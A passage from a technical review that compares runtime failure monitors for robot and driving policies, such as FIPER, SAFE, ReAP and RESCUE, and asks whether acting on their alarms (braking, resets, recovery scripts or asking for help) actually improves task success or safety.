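The study's most striking figure is that FIPER predicted 91% of all failures. This result depends on the type of threshold and on the rule for combining the signals:

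| Alarm rule | Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Time-varying, no guarantee | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals | Time-varying, conformal | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals | Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal | Time-varying, no guarantee | 100% | 95% |
| Either signal | Time-varying, conformal | 98% | 82% |
| Either signal | Constant, conformal | 93% | 57% |

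If either signal alone can trigger an alarm, the monitor catches nearly every failure and does so earlier, but it also flags most successful runs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues suggest that this could still be worthwhile where a failure might injure someone or break something expensive.

The FIPER paper also takes the 91% recall as evidence that failures come with novelty and uncertainty at the same time. Both signals also exceeded their thresholds in 35% of successful runs, which weakens this evidence. If one run in ten failed, only about 22% of FIPER's alarms would be correct. The 91% also comes from the one type of threshold without a conformal guarantee. With a guaranteed threshold that varied over time, recall fell to 72%, and the first correct alarm came 47% of the way through the maximum run length instead of 30%.

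Even the guaranteed thresholds produced more false alarms than the researchers' limits of 1% to 10% allowed. This is probably because the guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration, and many test runs used altered objects or positions. The results for every monitor are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each one's window length and threshold type based on its scores across these same tasks.

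### Sentinel and FAIL-Detect

Two of the monitors that Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared with FIPER come from earlier systems. One of them, STAC, measures how much successive plans disagree where they overlap. It is half of Agia's Sentinel. The other half uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to check whether the robot is making progress. Later studies usually test STAC by itself, so their results may underrate Sentinel, since a stalled arm can produce perfectly consistent plans.

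The other, logpZO, is the score used in FAIL-Detect, the system of Xu, Nguyen and colleagues. It is computed only from observations and does not use the robot's planned actions. During training, a network learns to turn random noise into embeddings like those seen in successful runs. At runtime, the network works backwards from the current embedding to the noise that would have produced it. The score is the squared length of that noise. Unfamiliar embeddings tend to correspond to noise far from the typical range, so logpZO measures how novel the observations are.

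STAC did worse than action-chunk entropy on the tasks with the most choice. On block sorting it scored 48%, no better than guessing, compared with 65% for entropy, and on the rope it scored 67% compared with 82%. The two were level on the T-shaped object, and STAC was better on the chair (88% compared with 80%). Both chair results come from a physical robot, so moving from simulation to hardware doesn't by itself explain entropy's advantage.

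The period over which a monitor adds up its scores also matters. Sentinel adds them from the start of the run. Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that this can raise accuracy but delays the alarm, mainly because failed runs last longer and build up higher totals. The total therefore partly measures how long the robot has been working. FAIL-Detect uses only the score at the current moment, which caused false alarms in most successful runs.

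Long runs can also make other monitors look better than they are. If random noise has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold at each new plan, it will cross at least once in 18% of runs with 20 plans and in 45% of runs with 60. If failed runs tend to be longer, even a meaningless score will appear to predict failure.

### Uncertainty in vision-language-action models

FIPER's experiments used policies trained for one task each. Vision-language-action models handle many tasks, and they are so large that training an ensemble of them is expensive. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead make slightly altered copies of a single trained model. To each selected matrix of weights, they add a small random change:

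change = (σ / √d) × A × Bᵀ

d is the number of inputs to that part of the network, and σ sets the strength of the change. A and B are matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each, so this method generates and stores far fewer random numbers than changing every weight independently would. The original model and four altered copies each plan a movement, and the uncertainty score is the variance among the five plans. The robot carries out only the original model's plan.

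All five copies start from the same random noise, so any difference between their plans comes from the weights. Ordinary sampling changes the noise and keeps the weights fixed. Comparing the two methods directly tests the argument by Keller and colleagues that samples from one set of weights mostly reflect aleatoric uncertainty. If they are right, and if failures come mainly from gaps in training, differences between the copies' plans should predict failures better than differences between ordinary samples.

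Lee and Har ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model based on flow matching, 6,000 times in simulation on twelve sets of tasks with changed positions, surroundings or objects. The measure based on altering the model's weights had a higher AUC than the variance of ordinary samples on all twelve sets, with an average of 0.866 compared with 0.814. It did better than action-chunk entropy, which averaged 0.843, on only six sets. Much of its advantage over ordinary sampling may therefore come from the weakness of variance as a measure. Novelty scores had lower averages (0.736 and 0.625) but were the best predictors on two of the twelve sets.

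Some failures were hard to detect with any method. In one set where objects were in new positions, the highest AUC was 0.640, obtained by altering the model's weights. The model may have been following memorised movements. In another set, π0.5 picked up a bowl correctly and then put it where the plate had been in training.

The ranking changed on a physical arm. Lee and Har trained π0.5 to put a green cup in a box and then tested it with a black cup. It succeeded 30 times and failed 20 times.

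| Signal | AUC, simulation | AUC, physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance of ordinary samples | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Novelty, copying network | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Novelty, distance to clusters | 0.625 | 0.822 |

Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be more closely linked to failure than uncertainty is in a simple, single-task setting. The evidence is limited, with only 20 failures and one altered object, but it agrees with FIPER's chair experiment, where logpZO also beat uncertainty on a physical robot.

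Lee and Har describe their method as needing no training, but its strength, σ, has to be tuned. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the physical arm, where a value of 0.3 gave an AUC of 0.400, worse than guessing. They chose the value for the arm using 30 runs, 10 of which were failures, so a team with no recorded failures would need another way to choose it.

OpenVLA generates each movement as a string of tokens, as a language model generates words, and assigns every token a probability, so its uncertainty can be read directly. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four scores based on these probabilities could predict failure in simulated household tasks. Their balanced accuracy was between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing. Repeated sampling from the same model did better, at 55% to 67%, but takes more computation.

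### Monitors trained on labelled failures

A monitor can also learn to recognise failure from examples. SAFE, a system from 2025, established this approach. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE as a small network that reads the internal state of a vision-language-action model at each moment and estimates the risk that the run will eventually fail. The network learns from runs that people or a simulator have labelled as successes or failures. It doesn't measure uncertainty explicitly, though the internal state may contain signs of it.

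SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. Park and colleagues point out that this misleads the network about much of the run. A robot that grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, for example, makes its only mistake at the end. Their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, learns from the same labels but uses two different rules: the highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful one, and scores within a failed run should be higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

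Park and colleagues compared both learned monitors with four methods that sample ten movements at each step. The table gives balanced accuracy on simulated tasks that the monitors had not been trained on. It shows the more accurate of SAFE's two versions and whichever of the four sampling methods did best in each test.

| Model and benchmark | Action-chunk entropy | STAC | Best sampling method | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
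|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 60% | 62% | 67% | 78% | 83% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 61% | 49% | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| π0.5, VLABench | 59% | 59% | 59% | 64% | 71% |

The best uncertainty method scored lower in all three tests, even though it was chosen after the results were known. But using labelled failures didn't always produce a better monitor. SAFE's other version, which uses a network with memory, scored 69%, 61% and 48%, and the best sampling method beat it in two of the three tests.

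Park and colleagues also tested their monitor on a physical arm that handled cubes and kitchen objects. On tasks new to the monitors, Hide-and-Seek scored 91% and 97%, and the better version of SAFE scored 80% and 88%. The researchers left out the sampling methods because they were too slow to run in real time, so the experiment can't show how uncertainty would have ranked.

Learned monitors can fail when conditions change. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFE on a physical arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They measured its performance with the F₁ score, which gives equal weight to precision and recall. SAFE scored 0.41 with π0 and 0.75 with a related model, while a rule that always predicted failure scored 0.73 and 0.77. More than half of the runs failed, which raised that rule's score above what it would be in normal use, and the researchers averaged SAFE's scores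 over thresholds that included very strict ones. Even so, SAFE was much less reliable than its results in familiar conditions suggest.

SAFECAST, the successor to SAFE, adds runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. This raised the scores in the physical experiments to 0.54 and 0.81. The main comparison didn't include an uncertainty monitor, so it remains unclear whether one would have performed better under the same changes.

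### Whether the alarm comes before the failure

A learned monitor can score well by recognising a failure that has already happened. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* with a monitor called MIND, which breaks a policy's internal state into recognisable features, such as "the gripper is about to close", and learns which patterns accompany failure. With π0.5 in simulation, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, but half of its alarms came 10 or more steps after the failure had begun. With OpenVLA, the researchers' preferred version of MIND gave only 7% to 21% of its alarms before the failure began.

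Ahmed and colleagues regard late alarms as a sign that MIND responds to the failure itself and not to chance differences between runs. That makes MIND more useful for diagnosis, but a robot can't use a late alarm to avoid the mistake.

On a physical arm, MIND's main version was not clearly better than chance. Another version did better, catching 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. Its alarms typically came two seconds before an operator stopped the arm, but the operator usually intervened about two seconds after the attempt had gone wrong, so the alarms came at roughly the same time as the mistakes.

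In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues used an AI model to mark when each failure became apparent, and counted an alarm as correct only if it came no later than that moment. They scored monitors by the area under the curve of early recall against false-alarm rate, up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, divided by the maximum possible area. A monitor that raised alarms equally often in successful and failed runs would score at most 20%.

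In five simulated tests, STAC scored between 21% and 34% on tasks that the learned monitors had trained on, while the version of SAFE with memory scored between 63% and 76%. On new tasks, SAFE's scores fell to between 30% and 51%, while STAC's stayed about the same, at 18% to 36%. STAC didn't depend on examples of failure from particular tasks, so changing the tasks affected it less. Even on new tasks, though, it scored higher than this version of SAFE in only one of the five tests, and by less than two percentage points.

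Podolinsky and colleagues' own monitor, VLA-TuG, learns only from the part of each failed run before the failure. It scored between 39% and 48% on the new simulated tasks, but on new tasks with a physical robot it scored only 26% and SAFE 25%, not far above the 20% limit for an uninformative monitor. Podolinsky and colleagues report no physical-robot results for STAC. Early warning on unfamiliar physical tasks is therefore hard even for monitors that have learned from failures.

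### Predicting what an action will do

A monitor can predict what will happen if the robot carries out its plan, whereas uncertainty and novelty describe the present. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *ReAP*. They first trained a detector to estimate from camera images whether a run was failing. They then trained a second network to predict, from the current scene and the planned movement, how the detector would represent the scene afterwards. The detector scores this predicted representation as it would a real one, and the monitor raises an alarm if the risk is too high in either the present or the predicted future.

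Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with several uncertainty methods. One of them, ACCEL, measures uncertainty from how a flow-matching model turns noise into a movement. The table gives balanced accuracy. Where they tested both versions of SAFE, it shows the better one.

| Test | STAC | ACCEL | FIPER | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, OpenVLA | not tested | not tested | 81% | 69% | 77% |
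| Simulated, π0 | 58% | 78% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Simulated, π0.5 | 55% | 64% | 82% | 67% | 79% |
| Simulated, Fast-WAM | 51% | 56% | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Physical, folding cloth | 61% | 64% | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| Physical, stacking plates | 72% | 52% | 76% | 89% | 90% |
| Physical, picking up cubes | 55% | 53% | 80% | 68% | 80% |

STAC and ACCEL, which use uncertainty alone, trailed ReAP in every test. FIPER did much better and had the highest accuracy in two of the four simulated tests, although it had been given no examples of failure. A simpler novelty monitor scored 72%, 87%, 73% and 59% in those four tests. FIPER's combination of signals therefore helped considerably in two and made little difference in the others.

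FIPER achieved its accuracy partly by raising alarms later. With OpenVLA, its average first alarm came 81% of the way through a failed run, compared with 33% for ReAP, counting missed failures as 100%. With π0.5, the figures were 49% and 31%. On the physical arm, FIPER matched ReAP on cubes but was close to guessing on cloth. Entropy may be a poor predictor of failure on cloth if many different grasps are equally good.

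Liu and colleagues tested whether ReAP's predictions depended on the planned action by replacing each plan with one from another run of the same task. The prediction network's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. A plan therefore contains information about failure that a monitor can extract without measuring the robot's uncertainty.

The learned monitors also add less computing time. Planning a movement with π0.5 took 67 milliseconds on a large graphics processor. Each evaluation took about 224 milliseconds with FIPER or STAC, because both need repeated samples, and 81 milliseconds with ReAP's prediction network. SAFE added no measurable delay.

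Repeated samples also give the robot several plans to choose from. In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) trained a network to estimate how far each sampled movement is from what a human demonstrator would have done, and the robot carries out the movement with the lowest estimate. They report that this improved the choice of actions. A separate novelty score checks whether the situation is abnormal, because the best of several plans may still be a bad one. The network is again trained to estimate similarity to a demonstration, which is not a measure of safety.

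### Predicting danger instead of task failure

None of these comparisons separates harmless failures from dangerous ones. Lee and Har, for example, label a run on the physical arm as a failure if the robot runs out of time or if someone stops it for safety, so an arm that never finds the cup counts the same as an arm about to hit the table. Collisions in runs that end successfully, such as those Valle and colleagues found, are not counted as failures.

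*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, November 2026) does use safety as the outcome, though for mobile robots instead of arms. It tested whether general-purpose vision-language models can recognise danger from a robot's camera. The data were 25 recordings of robots moving indoors and through outdoor crowds, with 34,912 frames labelled safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Three models, Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, classified each frame using the 2 to 32 most recent images, with or without data on the robot's motion and its distance from obstacles. None of the models was trained specifically for the task.

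Qwen classified the frames most accurately overall, and its confidence best predicted whether its answer was right. InternVL was better at warning early in several set-ups. Adding motion and distance data could improve classification, but the effect varied between models. Farooq and colleagues also recorded whether warnings came in time to act on, too early, too late or not at all, which is closer to what an operator needs than accuracy on single frames.

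This study measures the monitor's uncertainty, not the robot's. If Qwen gives "safe" a probability of 40%, "potentially unsafe" 35% and "unsafe" 25%, the high entropy reflects uncertainty about how dangerous the scene is. The robot's controller may have no uncertainty about where to go next. The experiment therefore shows that an outside observer can give some early warning of danger, but it doesn't test whether the robot's decision uncertainty would have given the same warning. The study also ran the models only on recordings, so their warnings had no effect on what the robots did.

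## Experiments that act on the warning

A recording can show that an alarm came before a failure, but not that responding to it would have helped. The response might come too late, or it might spoil a run that was going to succeed. Only an experiment that acts on the alarm can show whether predicting a failure makes it possible to prevent it.

The invented delivery robot shows how acting on a useful predictor can do harm. In 100 runs, its monitor raised an alarm in 8 of the 10 unsafe runs and in 18 of the 90 safe ones. If the robot now brakes hard at every alarm, it prevents 4 of the 8 unsafe states but causes a collision from behind in 6 of the 18 safe runs. The number of unsafe runs rises from 10 to 12, even though the monitor predicts danger as well as before.

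Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this effect in software agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps. They trained a critic that predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94, then let it interrupt the agents by undoing an action or adding a warning. On a question-answering test, one agent's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points, while another's barely changed. If p is the share of tasks that fail without interruptions, r the share of those that interruptions turn into successes, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that interruptions cause to fail, the change in the success rate is pr − (1 − p)d. Interruptions help only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interruptions could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent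 failed 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose by 2.8 points. On the question-answering test, interrupting equally often but at random moments did about as much harm as interrupting when the critic predicted failure. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging alarms for coding agents by whether the action they trigger fixes the failure.

### Restarting a robot from the same moment

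Nobody can run the same moment twice on a physical robot, once with a response and once without. A simulator makes this possible. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used one to test two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on robot-arm tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. The robot attempts a task normally, and the researchers save the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 time steps.
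2. They restore each saved state they want to test and try two responses. In one, the model simply continues. In the other, the arm follows a fixed recovery script before the model takes over again: it freezes, lowers and releases what it is holding if necessary, and retracts.
3. They repeat each response at least four times with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, and up to 16 times when the result is close.
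4. They find the latest saved moment from which a response still has an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. They call this the recoverability horizon.

The estimate is deliberately cautious, so two successes in four attempts, for example, are not enough to count as a 50% chance. The full experiment covered 1,562 episodes, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 restarted runs (branches).

On a set of tasks with altered conditions, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of those failures contained a recoverable moment if the model simply continued, compared with 33 if the recovery script took over. The last recoverable moment came at a median of step 64 out of 220 with the script and step 44 without it. An alarm at step 60 could therefore be early enough for the script to work but too late for the model to recover by continuing.

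The script had no advantage with π0.5, where each response could recover 25 of 55 failures. In one condition where the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, the script reduced recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

Among failures with both an alarm and a recoverable moment, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last moment from which the policy could still have succeeded by continuing. This does not by itself show that the monitors' timing was poor, because the chance to recover often disappeared early. An alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

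Delaying recovery makes failure more likely. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) disturbed a simulated robot and started a recovery procedure after different delays. The robot succeeded in 73.3% of runs when recovery started immediately and in 58.3% when it started 40 steps later.

### How many false alarms a robot can afford

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, reset the scene and start again. This saves time if the run would have failed, but if it would have succeeded, the robot has to make another attempt, which might fail.

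Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the false-alarm rate at which the savings equal the losses:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d × c × (T − t)] / (Δ + C)

Δ = 1 + c × (tₛ − Tₛ)

The unit of cost is one reset of the scene. The researchers count the time taken by a typical successful run, 97 steps, as a tenth of a reset. They applied the formula to a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time. This monitor measures progress rather than uncertainty. The table gives its values with OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks.

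| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 13.72% |
| d | Share of failed runs with an alarm | 87.9% |
| c | Cost of one time step | 0.00103 resets |
| T | Length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| t | Average time of the alarm in failed runs | Step 133 |
| tₛ | Average time of a false alarm | Step 61.9 |
| Tₛ | Average length of the falsely stopped runs, had they continued | 116 steps |
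| C | Average cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.297 resets |

Stopping a failed run at step 133 saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.090 resets. The monitor catches 87.9% of failures, so the average saving per failure is 0.079 resets. There are 0.159 failures for every success, so the saving per successful run is 0.0125 resets. Each false alarm adds the equivalent of 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.241 resets. Stopping on the warning therefore saves resets overall only if false alarms occur in fewer than 0.0125 / 1.241 = 1.01% of successful runs.

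The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Using it raised the average effort needed to complete a task, measured in resets, by 0.0835, or 28%. With π0.5, the highest acceptable rate was 0.45%, but the actual rate was 7.04%.

Better detection would help only a little. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would lose time overall if it raised false alarms in more than about 3% of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT, or about 2% with π0.5. This is because resets take a long time compared with the time they save, and most runs succeed anyway.

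### Accurate monitors that saved nothing

One monitor measured decision uncertainty directly, by sampling eight movements from π0.5 at each planning step and calculating how much they differed. Its false-alarm rate was only 2.3%, close to the break-even rate for a monitor that catches every failure immediately. But this monitor didn't catch every failure immediately, and stopping at its alarms raised the estimated effort of completing a task, measured in resets, by 0.0235, or about 9%. The other monitors on the two main sets of runs raised it by more.

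Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared the usual measures of a monitor with the consequences of acting on its alarms. They applied five measures of accuracy or timing to each of 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and the monitors passed in 61 of the 75 cases. The monitors passed in none of the 15 combinations when the test was whether stopping at the alarm gave a better overall result than never stopping. Many of these results come from overlapping data, so they show a pattern but are not independent tests.

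The usual measures were favourable partly because failed runs were longer. All 262 failures ended at the 220-step time limit, and a score based only on run length separated them perfectly from the successes, with an AUC of 1.000. When the researchers scored only the early part of each run, the progress monitor's AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

Random alarms were too easy a comparison. In 5 of the 15 combinations, a monitor did better than random alarms raised equally often, but a deliberately reversed version of the progress monitor beat such alarms on all four test sets.

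Using the recovery script instead of a reset reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no clear saving on the main sets. The researchers also chose each alarm threshold to minimise cost. In five of eight set-ups, the resulting threshold triggered no alarms in the test runs.

Some monitors did save money when the robot was less reliable. A monitor modelled on SAFE, which learns from labelled failures, lowered costs in three of six evaluations with the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT. The largest saving was 0.0431 resets per task, in a condition where 34% of runs failed. According to the formula, a high failure rate helps because the monitor has more failures to cut short for each successful run it might interrupt. When p is 34%, there are 0.52 failures per success instead of 0.16.

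### If failures do harm

These results depend on how serious a failure is. In *RESCUE*, a failed run wasted time but hurt no one and broke nothing. Even a full failed run took only 0.23 times as long as a reset, so stopping early could never save much time. A monitor that prevents collisions could be far more valuable.

The following calculation is not from *RESCUE*, and its figures for harm are invented. Suppose that each OpenVLA-OFT failure also does damage worth 10 resets, and that stopping at the alarm halves the damage. A detected failure then saves 5 resets in addition to the 0.09 for time. The average cost of completing a task without the monitor, C, rises from 0.30 to about 1.89, because some attempts now end in damage. The affordable false-alarm rate becomes:

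f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × (0.09 + 5) / (0.944 + 1.89) ≈ 25%

The break-even rate has risen from about 1% to about 25%, above the monitor's actual rate of 7.25%. On the same assumptions, damage equivalent to only about 1.3 resets per failure would be enough for the monitor to break even. *RESCUE* therefore shows that these monitors don't save time overall, but it doesn't show that they would be useless for preventing harm.

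The calculation assumes that the alarm comes before the damage. If an arm knocks over a glass at step 50, stopping it at step 133 saves only time. The calculation also assumes that stopping is safe. A robot arm can usually freeze where it is, but a drone can't, and a car that stops in traffic may cause a different accident.

### Braking when a car is uncertain

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested an uncertainty monitor that could slow or stop a simulated car. The monitor was one of six alternatives to AutoAgent0, a system that checks a car's planned path and looks for another if it seems unsafe. All of them used the same planner, SparseDriveV2, on 160 routes in the CARLA simulator. Half of the routes contained unfamiliar hazards.

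The monitor computed an uncertainty score from the planner's 32 highest-scoring paths. This score rose when the path scores were spread evenly and when the top two were close. After three high readings in a row, the monitor sent a request to slow the car down, and then a request to stop it if the uncertainty continued. A rule-based check could reject these requests if the original path scored better.

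| Method | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| Braking at unsafe distances | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| Adjusting speed along the planned path | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

With the uncertainty monitor, the car succeeded on 74 routes instead of 102. To succeed, it had to finish without a collision, a serious traffic violation or a timeout. The driving score hardly changed, possibly because it gives partial credit for distance covered, so a car that stops and never sets off again fails the route but keeps some of its points.

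AutoAgent0's own safety check had a similar effect when its only response was to brake. In a separate test, it reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, while the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. Adding better detection of the surroundings and a set of manoeuvres for getting past obstacles then raised the success rate to 83.4%, although collisions rose to 0.145 per route. The uncertainty monitor might also have prevented collisions while causing more stops, but the comparison doesn't report its collisions separately.

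The comparison also does not show that uncertainty was a bad trigger, because adjusting the car's speed to avoid predicted collisions lowered the success rate almost as much without using uncertainty. To judge the trigger itself, the researchers would have needed to apply the same braking at other moments, such as random ones. They also tested each method only once on each route.

Two runs show how the monitor could miss danger. In one, the uncertainty score never triggered a response before the car hit animals crossing the road, so by this measure the system was confident when it failed. In the other, the score rose as the car approached a pedestrian but didn't stay high for the three readings in a row needed to trigger a response. That rule was meant to prevent false alarms, but because of it the car hit the pedestrian.

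### Braking when escape is difficult

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more successful braking experiment, but its signal doesn't measure uncertainty. The simulated car plans about one second ahead by finding the best-scoring path that keeps it away from obstacles. The calculation also gives each safety constraint a multiplier, a number that indicates how much the score would improve if that constraint were slightly looser. Dual stress is a weighted sum of these multipliers.

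In the simplest case, a car heading straight for an obstacle, the multiplier is the difference between the acceleration the car would choose without the obstacle and the highest acceleration that is safe. If the car would otherwise hold its speed but has to brake at 3 metres per second squared, the multiplier is 3. It can be 3 even when the controller's decision to brake involves no uncertainty.

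In six pairs of simulations, a second car cut in along the same path relative to the first. Dual stress stayed at zero when the neighbouring lane was open and rose to about 14 when a third car blocked that lane. Dual stress therefore measures how difficult it is to escape, which is closer to danger than decision uncertainty is.

Chahine and colleagues tested the alarm in 2,000 simulations of a one-tenth-scale car meeting six crossing vehicles. In 309, the car crashed although braking at the start of the simulation could have prevented it. Dual stress gave a timely alarm in 213 of these, compared with 146 for a set of 15 detectors based mostly on distance and time to collision. In 85 cases, only dual stress gave a timely alarm. The researchers reran those 85 with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided the collision in 82.

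They acknowledge that they didn't run a matched control, in which the car brakes equally hard at moments without an alarm. The other vehicles kept to fixed courses at constant speeds, so almost any early stop might have let them pass. If braking at a random earlier moment had also prevented 80 of the 85 collisions, the alarm would have contributed little. The reruns also included only simulations that had ended in a crash, so they can't show how often braking after a false alarm would leave the car in the path of another vehicle.

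### Separating the trigger from the response

In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of control that *Dual Stress* lacks. They tested a learned system for correcting π0.5's mistakes in 3,888 pairs of simulated episodes, one with correction and one without, and repeated the uncorrected runs to see how often the outcome changed by chance. The system raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points on a task with a hammer but had no detectable effect on the other three tasks.

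They then replaced the whole system with a simple rule that returned the arm to an earlier position at a fixed time. This rule also raised the success rate. They found no difference between it and the learned system, although their tests didn't consistently establish that the two were equivalent. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the robot a second try, regardless of what triggered it.

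*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty to switch between two controllers for a simulated laboratory robot. An ensemble of neural networks normally moved the arm. When the networks disagreed for long enough, a rule-based program took over. With five networks, success at picking up and placing a container rose from 64% to 98%. With 15 networks, success at inserting a vial into a rack rose from 42% to 68%. Success may have risen simply because the rule-based program was better at the tasks. Letting it take over at random times, or do the whole task, would show how much the uncertainty signal contributed.

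The gains in task success didn't always bring greater safety. In the insertion task, switching didn't reduce the share of runs in which the robot dropped a vial or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. Sometimes the program took over too late to correct the vial's position. In other runs, the robot seated a vial badly without enough disagreement to trigger the switch. In the lifting task, the program sometimes caused an unsafe event itself by taking over at a bad moment and tipping the object over.

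Recovery can also fail for reasons unrelated to the alarm. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes seven runs in which disagreement triggered a recovery but the robot didn't complete its task. In some, contact with an object made the situation worse. In others, the robot pursued the wrong goal or ran out of time.

The choice of response matters for humanoid robots too. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), a humanoid performing acrobatics could respond to the same alarm by returning to a standing position or by falling in a way that protects its head. In simulation, the robot fell more often when it always chose the protective fall than when it had no backup. The full system, which chose between the two responses, succeeded in 15 of 18 physical trials. Its alarm came from a failure predictor, so the trials provide evidence about how to respond to a warning but not about uncertainty as the source of that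 warning.

### Trials on physical robots

*SEVI* (2026) provides the most direct physical test of uncertainty as a trigger. It compared two rules for starting a recovery movement as a robot plugged in a USB connector, keeping the main controller, thresholds and recovery movement the same. One rule used only an estimate of risk, and the other also used epistemic uncertainty. Adding uncertainty increased task success and reduced unsafe events, both when the robot had to back away from an unintended contact and when it had to free itself after getting stuck.

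This result suggests that uncertainty does more than co-occur with unsafe behaviour, because it helped when used alongside a separate estimate of risk, and the researchers measured safety as well as success. However, the evidence is limited to one task, with three evaluation runs per condition. If the second trigger also made recoveries more frequent, that could explain part of the improvement.

Lyu and colleagues tested a monitor on a robot arm working near the edge of its safe area. The arm triggered its built-in protective stop in all 20 trials without the monitor and in 4 of 20 with it. In the other 16, the monitor halted the arm before it entered the danger zone. The monitor used their novelty score, not a measure of decision uncertainty. Because every unmonitored run ended in a protective stop, the trials couldn't test for false alarms.

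A system can also respond by asking a person for help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot arm samples ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model estimates which outcomes fit the instruction, and conformal prediction turns these estimates into a set of acceptable options. If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, such as which bin the person meant. If the only option is "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take control.

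When the instructions were ambiguous, the ability to ask questions raised the physical robot's success rate by 15 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues also compared their method with requests triggered by disagreement within an ensemble. With the ensemble, people had to control the robot for 16% of the time in a cup-placing task and 26% in a block-inserting task. With the new method, the figures were 6% and 5%. Movements can differ widely even when all of them would work, so disagreement may cause unnecessary requests. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because answering a question counted as only one time step of human effort. It also measured task success and effort, not safety.

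A robot may need help that the available person can't give. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a four-legged Spot robot to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to improve matters. Neither condition is a measure of uncertainty. Twenty people each supervised the robot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking images of objects it had found. The robot explored an average of 569 square metres without alerts, 596 with alerts whenever it stopped moving or found no new ground, and 678 with the learned requests. The learned requests also reduced the number of alerts per session from 17 to about 11.

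In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026), a walking humanoid robot switches to a balancing controller if its monitor rates its state as unrecoverable or highly uncertain. This reduced failures in simulation, but because either condition can trigger the switch, the result doesn't show how much uncertainty contributed. Under the strongest pushes, confident predictions of a fall came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's body hit the ground, which may be enough time to start a protective movement but not for a person to respond. The evidence from the physical robot is only qualitative.

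## Records from deployed vehicles and accident investigations

Field records could show how often vehicles meet hazards on public roads. Simulations and laboratory trials lack this base rate because researchers choose the hazards. With it, researchers could realistically estimate how many alarms would be false.

Most of these records, however, can't be used to test the hypothesis because they contain no measure of the vehicle's uncertainty. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode because its technology fails or the driver has to take over for safety. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), the reports contain the vehicle's ID number, the date and place, a description of the cause, and the miles driven autonomously. The descriptions are hard to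 compare. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which covers more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, notes that they are often ambiguous because some companies give more detail than others.

Disengagement reports also leave out harmless hesitation. If a car hesitates at a junction for four seconds and then crosses safely, its developer has no disengagement to report. Without a count of these cases, nobody can calculate what share of uncertain moments leads to danger.

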